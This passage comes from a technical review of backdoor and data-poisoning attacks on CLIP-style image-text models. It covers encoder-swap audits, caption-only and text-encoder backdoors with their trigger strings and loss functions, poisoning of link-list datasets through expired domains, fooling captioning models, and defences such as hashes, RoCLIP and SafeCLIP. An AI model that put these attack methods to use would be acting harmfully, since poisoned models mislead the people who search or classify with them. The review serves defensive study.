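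| Neither | 0% | 1.9% | 83.6 |

Either encoder could learn most of the attack by itself. Training only the text encoder put an aeroplane in first place more often than training only the image encoder did, but put one in the top ten less often. The experiment doesn't show which encoder is responsible for the attack when both are trained.

The team tried to find out which encoder carries the backdoor by measuring how far the embeddings of test samples differed between a clean and a poisoned model, but the results conflict. In the main comparison, image embeddings moved further on both datasets. In five repeated runs on Flickr-PASCAL, text embeddings moved further, with an average cosine distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for image embeddings. With one caption per image instead of several, image embeddings again moved slightly further. Both encoders clearly change, but which one changes more seems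 to depend on details of the set-up. An encoder could also change a lot without contributing much to the attack.

### Captions chosen for their background

*ToxicTextCLIP* describes an attack on models trained from scratch in which the attacker writes captions but does not alter images. The attack looks for captions whose other words, besides the target word, also suit the target class. Searching a dataset for the target word alone can return a caption about bread that also mentions a car seat or a football match, and those words weaken the poisoned picture's association with bread.

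The first stage selects captions. For each caption of the target class, it removes up to a set number of words in every possible combination and looks for the remainder that best describes the background. Write $g$ for the text encoder and $f$ for the image encoder of an existing CLIP model, $x$ for the image that belongs to the caption, and $z$ for the average embedding of several prompts for the target class. The chosen remainder $r^{*}$ is the one that maximises

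$$
\cos(g(r),f(x))-\cos(g(r),z)
$$

This favours words that fit the picture but not the class. It might keep "kitchen table" from "a fresh loaf of bread on a kitchen table" and drop "bread". The attacker then ranks the full captions by the similarity between $g(r^{*})$ and $z$. A kitchen table is presumably closer to bread than a car seat is, so the kitchen caption would rank higher.

The second stage writes more captions, because there are often too few to choose from. In a collection of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had fewer than 30 suitable captions. The attacker takes the embedding of a selected caption and adds 0.3 times the embedding of its image. A small Transformer then turns the result, together with embeddings of the image's patches, back into text. The attacker keeps the candidates that share the fewest words with the captions already chosen. The new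 captions can go through both stages again. They score as more fluent than the original web captions on a standard measure of how predictable text is to a language model.

The researchers trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP for ten passes on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. For targeted poisoning, they picked 24 images, gave each a random ImageNet class as its wrong label, and wrote 35 captions per image. The attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 images (95.83%), while a baseline adapted from the attack by Yang and colleagues succeeded for 15. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the contribution of each of the attack's two stages is less certain. Leaving out either stage reduced the successes to 20 or 21, and the paper's text and table differ on which omission gave which figure.

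The fair comparison for the 95.83% is with the baseline, which used the same set-up. The figure doesn't mean that this attack is more efficient than the three-pair attack by Carlini and Terzis from 2021, because with 35 pairs per target in a million, the poisoning rate for each target was 35 times as high.

The backdoor's trigger was the sentence "Please return high-quality results." The attacker added it to captions from other classes and paired them with 50 pictures of boats. When the researchers then added the sentence to COCO captions and used them as search queries, the top result was a boat 98.68% of the time, compared with 0.38% in a model without the attack. Adding the same trigger to randomly chosen captions gave 64.41%. With the meaningless word "zx" as the trigger and 100 poisoned pairs on 20 boat pictures, the attack reached 92.66%. Models trained on a million pairs from the noisier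 YFCC collection were harder to backdoor, at 79.10% for the sentence and 70.62% for the word. The paper reports that the attacks partly survived three defences.

These results show that captions alone can give an attacker control over both labels and search results, at least in small models, but they don't establish which encoder changed. In the targeted attack, it's probably the image encoder, because training pulls one picture towards 35 different captions. In the backdoor, the trigger reaches only the text encoder, so that encoder is the obvious candidate, but training could also fit the poisoned pairs by moving boat pictures towards where the text encoder already places the trigger sentence.

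### Swapping clean and poisoned encoders

*Beyond Native Success*, the 2026 audit by Xiang and colleagues, tests this directly. Their method, DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), keeps a poisoned checkpoint unchanged and tests it in different uses, including zero-shot classification, a classifier trained on the frozen image embeddings, text search, and picking the best image from a short list. If a trigger can't enter a system, as with a text trigger in a system that reads only images, DIFE records the test as not applicable rather than as a failed attack.

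The team reproduced five published attacks, all starting from OpenAI's ViT-B/32 weights, and did most of the tests on CIFAR-10. For four of them, they combined the image encoder from either the clean or the poisoned model with the text encoder from either one:

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
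| BadCLIP (Liang and colleagues) | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Backdoor of Carlini and Terzis | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100% |
| *ToxicTextCLIP* | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.09% |

In the first three rows, the figures are attack success rates among ten classes, so about 10% is chance. All three attacks worked almost perfectly with the poisoned image encoder and a clean text encoder, and not at all the other way round. To express this as one number, write $a_{00}$ for the result with two clean encoders, $a_{10}$ for the result with only the image encoder poisoned, and $a_{11}$ for the result with both poisoned. The share of the effect that the image encoder produces by itself is

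$$
\frac{a_{10}-a_{00}}{a_{11}-a_{00}}
$$

For all three attacks it is at least 0.9999. Xiang and colleagues assign a backdoor to one encoder only if that encoder's share is above 0.7 and clearly larger than the alternatives, and the full effect, $a_{11}-a_{00}$, is at least 0.05 in absolute value.

The BadEncoder result is mainly a check of the method, because Jia and colleagues designed that attack to change only the image encoder. The other two results are more informative because CLIP's loss can change either encoder. They support Carlini and Terzis's argument that varied captions push the change into the image encoder.

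These three attacks also had success rates above 99.9% against a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. But in the 2021 experiments, a linear probe was sometimes unaffected by the backdoor. The reproduced attack can't be used to explain that result, because it starts from an accurate model and uses only ten classes.

Starting from OpenAI's weights also makes the swap possible. Two models trained separately from scratch arrange their embeddings in unrelated directions, so one model's image encoder won't match the other's text encoder, even if both are clean. Encoders lightly fine-tuned from the same checkpoint still match. The result therefore applies to altered checkpoints. To test a model trained from scratch on poisoned data, researchers could freeze its image encoder, train a new text encoder to match it on clean pairs, and see whether the trigger still works.

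### Whether image backdoors affect search

In the audit's image-text retrieval test, the same three attacks scored only 0.01%. Xiang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that works almost perfectly in classification may have no effect when the model is reused for search. That is plausible if neither the user's typed query nor any image in the collection contains the trigger, because nothing then activates the backdoor.

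It's less plausible if the triggered image is the query. Zero-shot classification is a retrieval task in which the image is the query and the prompts are the collection, so an image embedded next to the prompt for "aeroplane" should also be near longer captions about aeroplanes. An attacker might also add triggered pictures to the collection, so that they come up when people search for the target class. The audit's description of the test allows triggers in either images or text and doesn't make clear which produced the 0.01%.

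Other experiments found strong effects on retrieval. *ToxicTextCLIP* also tested the image backdoor of Carlini and Terzis, which put the attacker's target in first place 79.27% of the time. The paper's rewritten captions raised this to 85.73%. Bai and colleagues tested their attack on learned prompts by using triggered photographs as queries, and the target came first 98.3% of the time. The audit measured 0.1% for that attack on retrieval, but it used standard text without the poisoned prompts that the attack requires. When Xiang and colleagues kept both the poisoned prompts and the trigger, the attack succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. With either one missing, the success rate fell to about 10%. The near-zero retrieval scores therefore apply to one search setup and don't show that image backdoors are harmless in search engines.

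### The reproduction of ToxicTextCLIP

The audit found no stable effect from *ToxicTextCLIP* in any combination of encoders. Adding the trigger to a query also didn't move the attacker's target up a ranked list, and the share of queries that ranked the target first fell by 2.5 percentage points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning a model through its captions doesn't necessarily give the attacker control of the text encoder.

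The conclusion is reasonable as a general warning, but this reproduction is weak evidence for it, because if a checkpoint contains almost no backdoor, swapping its encoders can't show where the backdoor is. Xiang and colleagues say they audit a checkpoint only if it shows the behaviour its original paper describes. Yet when they tested their copy on Conceptual Captions in the way the attack was designed for, the target appeared in the first five results only 7.5% of the time. The best of seven other combinations of poisoning rate, training length and caption selection reached 21.5%. In the original experiments on the same dataset, both text triggers exceeded 98%.

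The original study trained a ResNet-50 from random weights, while the audit fine-tuned a Vision Transformer that OpenAI had already trained. The audit also took its ranking test from CIFAR-10, whose images have only class names for captions. Even if the attack fails on an already trained model, it may still work on the models it was designed for.

The trained starting weights may not be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues also began with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, and 125 poisoned pairs redirected searches even when training changed only the text encoder. This shows that false captions can alter a trained text encoder, but it isn't a direct test, because the attack used whole classes and no trigger. A fair test would first reproduce the original result at full strength and then look for the encoder responsible.

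### Backdoors built into the text encoder

Xiang and colleagues built a poisoned text encoder, BadTextTower, because none of the five attacks in their audit reliably produced one. It had a clear precedent, although they present it as filling a gap. In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) had already put backdoors into CLIP's text encoder alone, mainly to control Stable Diffusion. One of their triggers was the Cyrillic letter "о", which looks the same as the Latin "o" but has a different character code. Putting it in a prompt about boats on a lake could produce pictures of the singer Rick Astley.

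Their method resembles BadEncoder, but with text in place of images. Write $g$ for the clean text encoder, $g'$ for the altered copy, $w$ for an ordinary caption, $w\oplus b$ for a caption with the trigger, and $q$ for the attacker's target text. Training minimises

$$
-\operatorname{mean}_{w}\big[\cos(g'(w),g(w))\big]-\beta\operatorname{mean}_{w}\big[\cos(g'(w\oplus b),g(q))\big]
$$

where $\beta$ is a weight. The first term keeps ordinary captions in place, and the second moves triggered captions to the target text. The attacker needs only a collection of texts, and implanting one backdoor took less than two minutes. Struppek and colleagues put 32 backdoors into one encoder with only a slight loss of zero-shot accuracy. They then used it to search the web dataset LAION-5B, and changing a single character in the query brought up images close to the corresponding target text. They illustrated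 this with examples and didn't measure a success rate.

BadTextTower puts a trigger, the meaningless string "xbtd", in front of a prompt about cars to make the prompt match pictures of aeroplanes. Xiang and colleagues trained only the text encoder, for ten passes over CIFAR-10. One part of their loss makes aeroplane pictures match the triggered car prompt best, and moves that prompt closer to the aeroplane prompt than to the ordinary car prompt. A second part preserves the model's normal predictions. A third stops the trigger from making prompts match pictures of other things or changing the meaning of other prompts.

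When the triggered car prompt replaced the ordinary one in the list of classes, the model assigned it to 99.1% of aeroplane pictures, and clean accuracy was 98.0%. When the team swapped encoders, the rate was 99.1% with the poisoned text encoder and 0.1% with a clean one, regardless of the image encoder. The result held for three source classes and two trigger strings, though aeroplanes were always the target.

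The backdoor also worked on natural photographs. The team ran 200 searches for cars and other vehicles over 5,000 COCO images, 250 of which matched words for aeroplanes. Adding the trigger raised the share of searches that ranked an aeroplane first by 52.5 percentage points, and every triggered search had one in the top five. In another test, a clean copy of Stable Diffusion produced 500 groups of six images, with one image of the target in each group, and CLIP picked the best image from each. The clean CLIP model picked the target 24.8% of the time with the ordinary query, and the poisoned one picked it every time with the triggered query. A poisoned CLIP model used to select images can therefore determine what a user sees even when the image generator is clean.

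The other attacks in the audit either had almost no effect in these tests or made the target less likely to win. These results are weak evidence about the strength of the image-side attacks, because those attacks have no text trigger to put in the query.

Like BadEncoder, BadTextTower requires the attacker to publish a checkpoint. Someone must also get the trigger into the victim's queries, which Struppek and colleagues suggest an attacker could do with an online tool that offers to improve prompts. Systems that keep only the image encoder are safe from BadTextTower, and a classifier built on its image embeddings gave the target label only 0.17% of the time.

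A high success rate with a text trigger doesn't by itself show that the text encoder is at fault. Xiang and colleagues repeated the training with the text encoder frozen, so that only the image encoder could change. The model still matched 99.1% of aeroplane pictures to the triggered car prompt, and a triggered search of CIFAR-10 images still returned an aeroplane first every time. Training had presumably moved the aeroplane pictures towards the existing embedding of the triggered prompt. The choice of encoder mattered more in the harder task of reordering a fixed list of candidates, where the trigger raised the target's share of first places by 96.5 points with the text encoder trained and by 21.5 points with the image encoder trained. As in the frozen-encoder experiments by Yang and colleagues, either encoder could learn much of the false link.

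## What has been observed in real datasets and released models

In all the experiments described so far, researchers added the poison themselves. In the same study as their LAION-400M training run, Carlini and colleagues also examined public datasets and the websites behind them to find out whether an outsider could get images into a real training set, and whether anyone had done so.

### Datasets that are lists of links

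LAION's datasets list the web addresses of images and don't include the images themselves. Each of the 5.8 billion entries in LAION-5B gives an image's address, its caption and some measurements, including the cosine similarity that a CLIP model assigned to the pair. Conceptual Captions and many other large public collections take the same form. The images in LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing other people's pictures raises copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset runs a program that downloads whatever image it finds at each address.

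The list's makers may have checked an image months or years before a user downloads it. LAION dropped image-caption pairs whose similarity was too low, but it scored the file that was at the address on the day of the check. If someone later replaces a photograph of apples with one of a beagle, the entry keeps its old caption and score. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the list's makers and its users get different images from the same address.

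Users could run the similarity filter again on the images they download, which would probably catch many crude swaps. The LAION-400M run apparently didn't include this second check, so its success rates don't measure how well the attack would work against users who do it.

Split-view poisoning also depends on a delay between collecting the list of image links and downloading the images. A company that gathers its own image-caption pairs, as Meta did from public Facebook and Instagram posts, can save each image together with its caption. An attacker then has to publish the false pair before collection and get it past the company's filters.

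### The price of expired domains

To swap an image, an attacker needs control of its address, and the simplest way to get it is to buy the domain. Owners rent domain names, so if an owner stops paying, the next buyer can put any file at the old addresses. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or take over linked email accounts.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if the name no longer existed in all four lookups, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names that speculators already owned, because buying those is often slow and expensive. They then calculated how many images $1,000 would cover, starting with the domains that offered the most images per dollar. The table shows five of the datasets. The shares for sale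 are minimums, and the last column multiplies them by the size of the dataset.

| Dataset | Pairs | Released | Share on expired domains | Share for sale for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 2021 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
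| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets generally have more expired links. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.5% of the links had expired. But new datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 was already enough to buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. The dataset had taken nearly a year to compile, and some of the first domains visited had expired in the meantime.

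The study estimated that controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for one year would have cost $60 at July 2023 prices. That share is about 41,000 images in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, far more than the 1,000 images per target in the training run.

A backdoor can't be assumed to cost $60, even though 0.01% is also the poisoning rate that worked for backdoors in small models, because the attacker can't change the captions that came with the images on the cheapest domains. A banana backdoor at that rate in LAION-400M would need 41,000 captions about bananas. All the expired domains together, including those not for sale, held about 2.9 million images, so one caption in 70 would have to mention bananas. The attack becomes realistic only if a few hundred or a few thousand pairs are enough at that scale, which no experiment has tested for backdoors. The evidence is better for targeted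 poisoning, where the captions for all ten wrong labels in the training run came from domains that together cost no more than $1,000.

### Who still downloads the lists

Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards. To find out whether anyone was still downloading it, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests for a year from August 2022. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so downloading programs skipped the file.

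The team's domains received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The team counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of that address's requests also had to be for images in the dataset. This method misses downloads spread across several machines, but the team still counted at least 29 downloads a month for Conceptual Captions, 10 for LAION-400M and 7 for LAION-2B-en, and more than 800 in total across the datasets.

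Many visitors requested the images in exactly the order of the published list. That order is random, so these visitors were very likely downloading the dataset. About three-quarters of the traffic came from a single program, img2dataset, so it is a natural place to add a security check.

The logs don't show who the visitors were or what they trained, so a student's practice model would look the same as a model with millions of users. The numbers are several years old, and LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023 and published a revised version in August 2024.

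### The search for past attacks

Anyone could have carried out this attack for years, so the team also looked for signs that someone had, by searching for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers had the original files for Conceptual Captions. When they compared images by appearance, only one domain with more than ten images fitted the description. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. Comparing the files exactly added two more domains, but in both cases the registration had lapsed temporarily and the same owner had re-encoded the images.

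For LAION-400M, the team had only the CLIP embeddings of the original images, so they compared these with embeddings of images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By August, 183 million images (45% of the dataset) had changed, on 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. Those were too many domains to check for ownership by hand, so the team looked at a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found nothing malicious.

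That is good evidence against a large, careless attack, such as someone buying the domains with the most images and replacing everything on them, but weak evidence against a small one. If an attacker had bought ten domains and the team had checked 4,000 at random, the chance of checking any of the ten would have been about 1%. Some ownership records were also redacted, which would hide a sale.

The method also can't detect several kinds of attack. A false image-text pair that was already online when LAION first collected the data would show no later change. Someone who broke into a website could alter its images without the domain changing owners. An attacker could also keep the new image's embedding close to the old one's, or serve the poisoned file to only some visitors.

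The speculator's advertisements were a harmless version of split-view poisoning, since anyone who downloaded those images got advertisements paired with the old captions. Dead links have had a similar effect in Conceptual Captions. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found notices that an image was no longer available, each still paired with the missing image's caption. These accidents show that replaced images do end up in training data, although they act as noise rather than an attack because they have no consistent target.

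### File hashes and what they cost

A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and in practice nobody can construct another file with the same hash as a given one. If the makers of a dataset publish a hash for every image, the downloading program can recompute each hash and discard any file that doesn't match. This prevents split-view poisoning, as long as the original file was clean and users run the check.

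When Carlini and colleagues began, only two of the ten datasets they studied had such hashes, and both were small collections of faces. Of the six popular download scripts they examined for each, only one checked the hashes. After they contacted the maintainers, those of six datasets published hashes, including the maintainers of both Conceptual Captions collections and LAION-400M. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset.

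A hash check can't distinguish an attack from ordinary website maintenance. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. The other 1.8 million had changed, and websites often resize, crop or re-compress their pictures. Requiring matching hashes therefore discards 62% of the available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

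Checking images against a perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes to an image, would keep more of the data, and COYO-700M includes one. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so this check mainly protects against accidental changes.

The reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no flaw in any established protection. Carlini and colleagues agreed that the attack depends on missing checks, but answered that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them. Three more such datasets had appeared without checks after the team first published its findings. The team compared the attack to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. SQL injection remains a problem because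 programmers don't always use defenses that have long been known.

The reviewers are right that the weakness lies in how people distribute data rather than in CLIP, but the reply is convincing about practice. Checking hashes discards most of a dataset, so developers did not simply forget an obvious precaution. According to Carlini and colleagues, LAION made its hashes optional because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

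In early 2023, LAION computed hashes of the original images in response to the poisoning study. For Re-LAION-5B, the revised list of 2024, it compared these hashes with lists from child-protection organisations to find links to suspected child sexual abuse material without anyone having to open the images (LAION, 2024). The comparison could find only images already on those lists. It produced 2,236 matches, although LAION had tried to filter out such material when it built the dataset, and LAION concluded that current filters aren't reliable enough by themselves. The matched images were not poison, but a targeted attack might use a similar number, and automated filters had missed them among billions of others.

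The same hashes can protect people who download Re-LAION-5B against later image swaps, but they can't reveal earlier ones. The links date from September 2022 or before, so if someone replaced an image before LAION computed its hash, the replacement could now count as the genuine file.

### Birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

A model can also acquire something like a backdoor without an attacker. Huang and colleagues ran their outlier detector on the ordinary Conceptual Captions dataset and inspected the highest-scoring images. Besides notices about missing images, they found 798 very similar pictures, all with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These made up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate that was enough for a deliberate backdoor.

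Huang and colleagues suspected a natural backdoor, a trigger-like association that a model learns from repetitive web data. To test this, they searched for a pattern that would make a model match any image with the cake caption. Write $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder, $c$ for the cake caption, $\Delta$ for the pattern and $m$ for a mask that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel of an image $x$. The search adjusts $m$ and $\Delta$ to minimise

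$$
-\cos\big(f(x'),g(c)\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\big(\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big),\qquad x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. (The formula printed in the paper lacks the first minus sign, but without it the search would push the image away from the caption.) The second term keeps the covered area small. TV, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so the last term favours smooth patterns over noise.

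The team ran the search for 250 steps on each of two models, one they had trained on Conceptual Captions and a public OpenCLIP ResNet-50 trained on Conceptual 12M. When they attached the recovered patterns to ImageNet test images, the patterns worked 92.38% of the time on the first model and 98.92% on the second. ImageNet has no birthday cake class, so the team presumably added the cake caption to the list of captions.

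These figures don't prove that either model had learned a backdoor, because the patterns could be adversarial patches that would also fool a clean model. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran two searches with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption, which gave patterns that worked 45.37% and 13.09% of the time. They took the gap between these rates and 92.38% as a sign that the cake is a real trigger.

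But the cake search started with one of the cake pictures as its pattern, while the shark searches started with random values. This gave the cake search a large advantage, especially over only 250 steps. A fair comparison would start the shark search from a photograph of a shark, or the cake search from random values. The 45% shark result also shows that the method can fool a model on nearly half of all images even when no backdoor is suspected.

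The cake pattern also depicts its own target, unlike the meaningless patch in an ordinary backdoor. A photograph of a bus with a birthday cake pasted onto it does contain a birthday cake, so a model that chooses the cake caption isn't entirely wrong. The finding is more worrying if the model still chooses that caption when only a small fragment of the pattern is pasted in, one that no person would recognise as a cake. The success rate should therefore be interpreted alongside the size of the pattern.

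The count of 798 repeated cake pictures comes from Conceptual Captions, but the public model was trained on Conceptual 12M, a separate dataset. If the repeated pictures caused the effect, Conceptual 12M should contain many of them too, which could be checked by counting. A more direct test would be to remove the cake pictures from Conceptual Captions, retrain, and see whether the same pattern still works. The natural backdoor is plausible, because 798 repetitions are more than enough to plant a deliberate one, but the experiment so far shows only that both models respond very strongly to a cake-like pattern.

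### Machine-written captions

Since these datasets appeared, many developers have begun to replace web captions with captions written by a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 image generators. Among those released from DALL-E 3 (2023) onwards, all eight with documentation on their captions used machine-written captions.

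Some CLIP-style models are now trained on synthetic text too. *BioCAP* (2025) describes a species-identification model that was trained on synthetic descriptions and is on average 8.8 percentage points more accurate than a predecessor trained without them. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) used the model CogVLM to write new captions for LAION images, and notes that not all of them are completely correct. But many models, such as MetaCLIP 2, still take their image-text pairs from the web.

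Generating new captions with a model defeats the simplest attacks. If the attacker's page pairs the beagle photograph with "a fresh loaf of bread", the captioning model replaces that text with a description of a dog. Swapping the image behind an old link also fails, because the new caption fits the new image.

The attacker can respond by fooling the captioning model instead. Wu and colleagues changed images slightly so that the captioning model would describe something else, for example a cat where people see a statue. To get past common protections as well, their stronger version minimises

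$$
d\big(\phi(J(x+\delta)),\phi(y)\big)-\alpha\cos\big(f(x+\delta),g(c)\big)
$$

while keeping every pixel change below a small limit. Here $x$ is the statue, $\delta$ the change, $y$ a real picture of a cat and $c$ its caption. $J$ stands for JPEG compression, $\phi$ for the image features inside the captioning model, and $d$ for the distance between two sets of features. The first term makes the compressed statue look like the cat to the captioning model. The second raises the pair's CLIP similarity, so that a filter will accept it.

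The basic attack, without compression or the second term, fooled three open captioning models on 71% to 93% of images, depending on the model and dataset. A CLIP similarity filter removed every poisoned pair while discarding 5% of the clean ones. Against the stronger attack, the same filter removed only 6% of the poisoned pairs, hardly better than discarding pairs at random. JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely, but the stronger attack still fooled the captioning model 89% of the time.

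When the developer used several captioning models and always kept the caption with the highest CLIP similarity, the attack succeeded on 99% of images, because the attacker had optimised for that score. Choosing more randomly among three models lowered the success rate to 38%.

In these tests, the attacker knew which captioning model and filter the developer used, and the tests covered only the four pairs of concepts that were easiest to confuse. A version of the attack without access to the captioning model, tuned on eight public image encoders, fooled commercial services from Microsoft 42% of the time and from Google 45% of the time. The similarity filter caught 13% of its images.

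Wu and colleagues then trained image generators, not CLIP classifiers. In most runs, they poisoned a quarter of the 12,500 training pairs, using 125 pairs for each of 25 concepts. A popular generator then failed to draw the requested concept 95% of the time, compared with 9% for a clean one. This is weak evidence about poisoning at web scale. It's also unclear how strongly such pairs would affect a CLIP encoder. If the encoder resembles the one in the filter, the altered statue image already matches the cat caption well, and CLIP's loss gives little weight to pairs that already match.

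*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) describes an attack that could create a backdoor more directly. Changing 7 of the 577 patches into which a captioning model divides an image made the model write a caption of the attacker's choice 94% to 96% of the time, and the same change worked on any image. If a developer used that model to caption training data, an attacker could add the pattern to unrelated pictures so that the model gives them false captions.

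### Filtering with another model

Filters based on CLIP similarity also have mixed results against poison with ordinary captions. In 2023 work on protecting CLIP during pre-training, Yang and colleagues first used a trained CLIP model to discard badly matched pairs. Even when the filter removed 75% or 85% of the poison, targeted attacks succeeded 53.84% of the time. This would be expected if a handful of pairs is enough for an attack, because the filter may leave that many behind. Liang and colleagues found that three filtering methods didn't consistently detect backdoor pairs whose captions partly fitted the image, and that their own BadCLIP++ pairs were the hardest to find.

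The filtering model may itself have a backdoor. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) tests this case with a method that uses CLIP to clean an ordinary classifier's training data. The researchers gave the CLIP model a patch backdoor, in some cases with the same trigger and target as the poison in the data. The method still removed the classifier's backdoor and didn't pass CLIP's backdoor on to it, although accuracy fell slightly when the two triggers matched.

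The result is encouraging but narrow. The method also measures the classifier's own uncertainty about each image, and that was enough to detect a simple, fixed patch. A developer who selects image-caption pairs by CLIP similarity alone lacks this second check. If the CLIP model is backdoored, it would rate a car picture containing the trigger as a good match for a banana caption, and the filter would keep the pair.

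### Deliberate poisoning outside the laboratory

People have begun to poison AI training data, though not in the way the CLIP studies describe. The clearest case with images is a tool for artists who don't want companies to train on their work. *Nightshade* (2023) introduces the tool's technique, which makes an image generator draw the wrong thing for a chosen word. In the simplest version, the attacker puts a false caption in the image's alt text, which browsers show only if the image fails to load. The full version alters the image instead. According to Wu and colleagues, this version survives recaptioning because the captioning model still describes the picture correctly.

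Other campaigns target language models. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links to faulty computer code where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. Landymore's *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (2026) reports that the organisers want to damage AI systems, but that it was unclear how many sites would join or whether companies could easily filter out the code. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to data poisoning. People spreading such misinformation once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to repeat a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The summary could have picked up the story from a page it had just retrieved, so this may not have involved training.

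No one has yet documented malicious poisoning of a CLIP-style model's training data. These campaigns show that some people have the motive and are willing to organise, which was less clear when Carlini and colleagues searched for it. Their search covered only two datasets and ended in August 2022. A successful targeted attack would also be easy to miss, because it barely affects accuracy on clean images.

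## Defences that clean the data or change pre-training

A developer who must train on web data can try to remove the poisoned pairs or change the training so that the model doesn't learn from them. File hashes can't expose a pair that was already false when it was hashed, and a similarity filter may miss the few pairs an attack needs. Several newer defences therefore look for signs of poison in what a model learns during training. Researchers have tested them on at most 12 million pairs, far fewer than a modern encoder trains on.

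### RoCLIP and its pool of captions

Early in training, clean pairs become similar faster than poisoned ones, as Yang and colleagues observed in 2023. Their defence, RoCLIP, uses this delay to give images new captions before the false ones take hold:

1. Keep a pool of caption embeddings, about 2% as many as there are training pairs. After each batch, add its captions and drop the oldest ones.
2. In every third pass through the data, find the caption in the pool that is most similar to each image.
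3. In that pass, use this caption in CLIP's loss instead of the image's own.
4. In the other passes, train on the original pairs.

Write $P$ for the pool. Step 3 replaces the caption embedding $t_i$ with

$$
\arg\max_{p\in P}\; v_i\cdot p
$$

If a photograph of a beagle has a caption about bread, the image's embedding is at first still closer to captions about dogs, so RoCLIP will probably pair it with one of those. This re-pairing does little harm when the original caption is correct, because a large pool of captions usually contains another that fits. RoCLIP also randomly alters the images and captions in every pass, for example by cropping or blurring images and deleting words from captions.

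Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 version of CLIP on a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. They gave each of 16 target images 50 false captions (0.005% of the data per target) and put a patch trigger on another 150 images. RoCLIP cut the number of successful targeted attacks from 15 to two and the backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. The researchers also tried up to 10,000 false captions per target (1% of the data). All 16 attacks then succeeded against an undefended model, but two succeeded against RoCLIP with matching in every second pass instead of every third.

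Much of the protection comes from the random alterations. In a smaller test on 100,000 pairs, the alterations without the pool reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 75% to 12.5% and that of backdoors from 42.3% to 0.33%. The pool without the alterations reduced these rates to 0% and 0.67%. Random cropping may explain part of the alterations' effect, since it often cuts off a patch in the corner of a picture.

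RoCLIP adds only about 6% to training time, but it lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%. Yang and colleagues call RoCLIP's zero-shot performance similar to CLIP's, which is fair for the average over their ten datasets (9.3% against 10.4%) but not for ImageNet. Linear probes improved, from 22.2% to 24.1% on ImageNet, mainly because of the random alterations. Matching in every second pass did more damage, lowering zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 21.3%.

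### SafeCLIP and the two sets of pairs

Poisoned pairs become hard to detect early in training by the similarity between image and caption. In the RoCLIP team's test, after one pass of ordinary training at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a similarity threshold that removed 75% of the poisoned pairs also removed 98.3% of the clean ones. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, therefore start training without matching images to captions.

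SafeCLIP first trains each encoder separately for five passes over the data. The image encoder learns to place an altered copy of a photograph close to that photograph's nearest neighbour in a pool of other images, and the text encoder does the same with captions. When a photograph of a beagle has been given a false caption about bread, the photograph ends up among other dogs and the caption among other captions about bread. SafeCLIP then trains for one pass with CLIP's loss, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate. This pass is strong enough to connect large groups, such as dog pictures and dog captions, but too weak to connect one beagle with bread.

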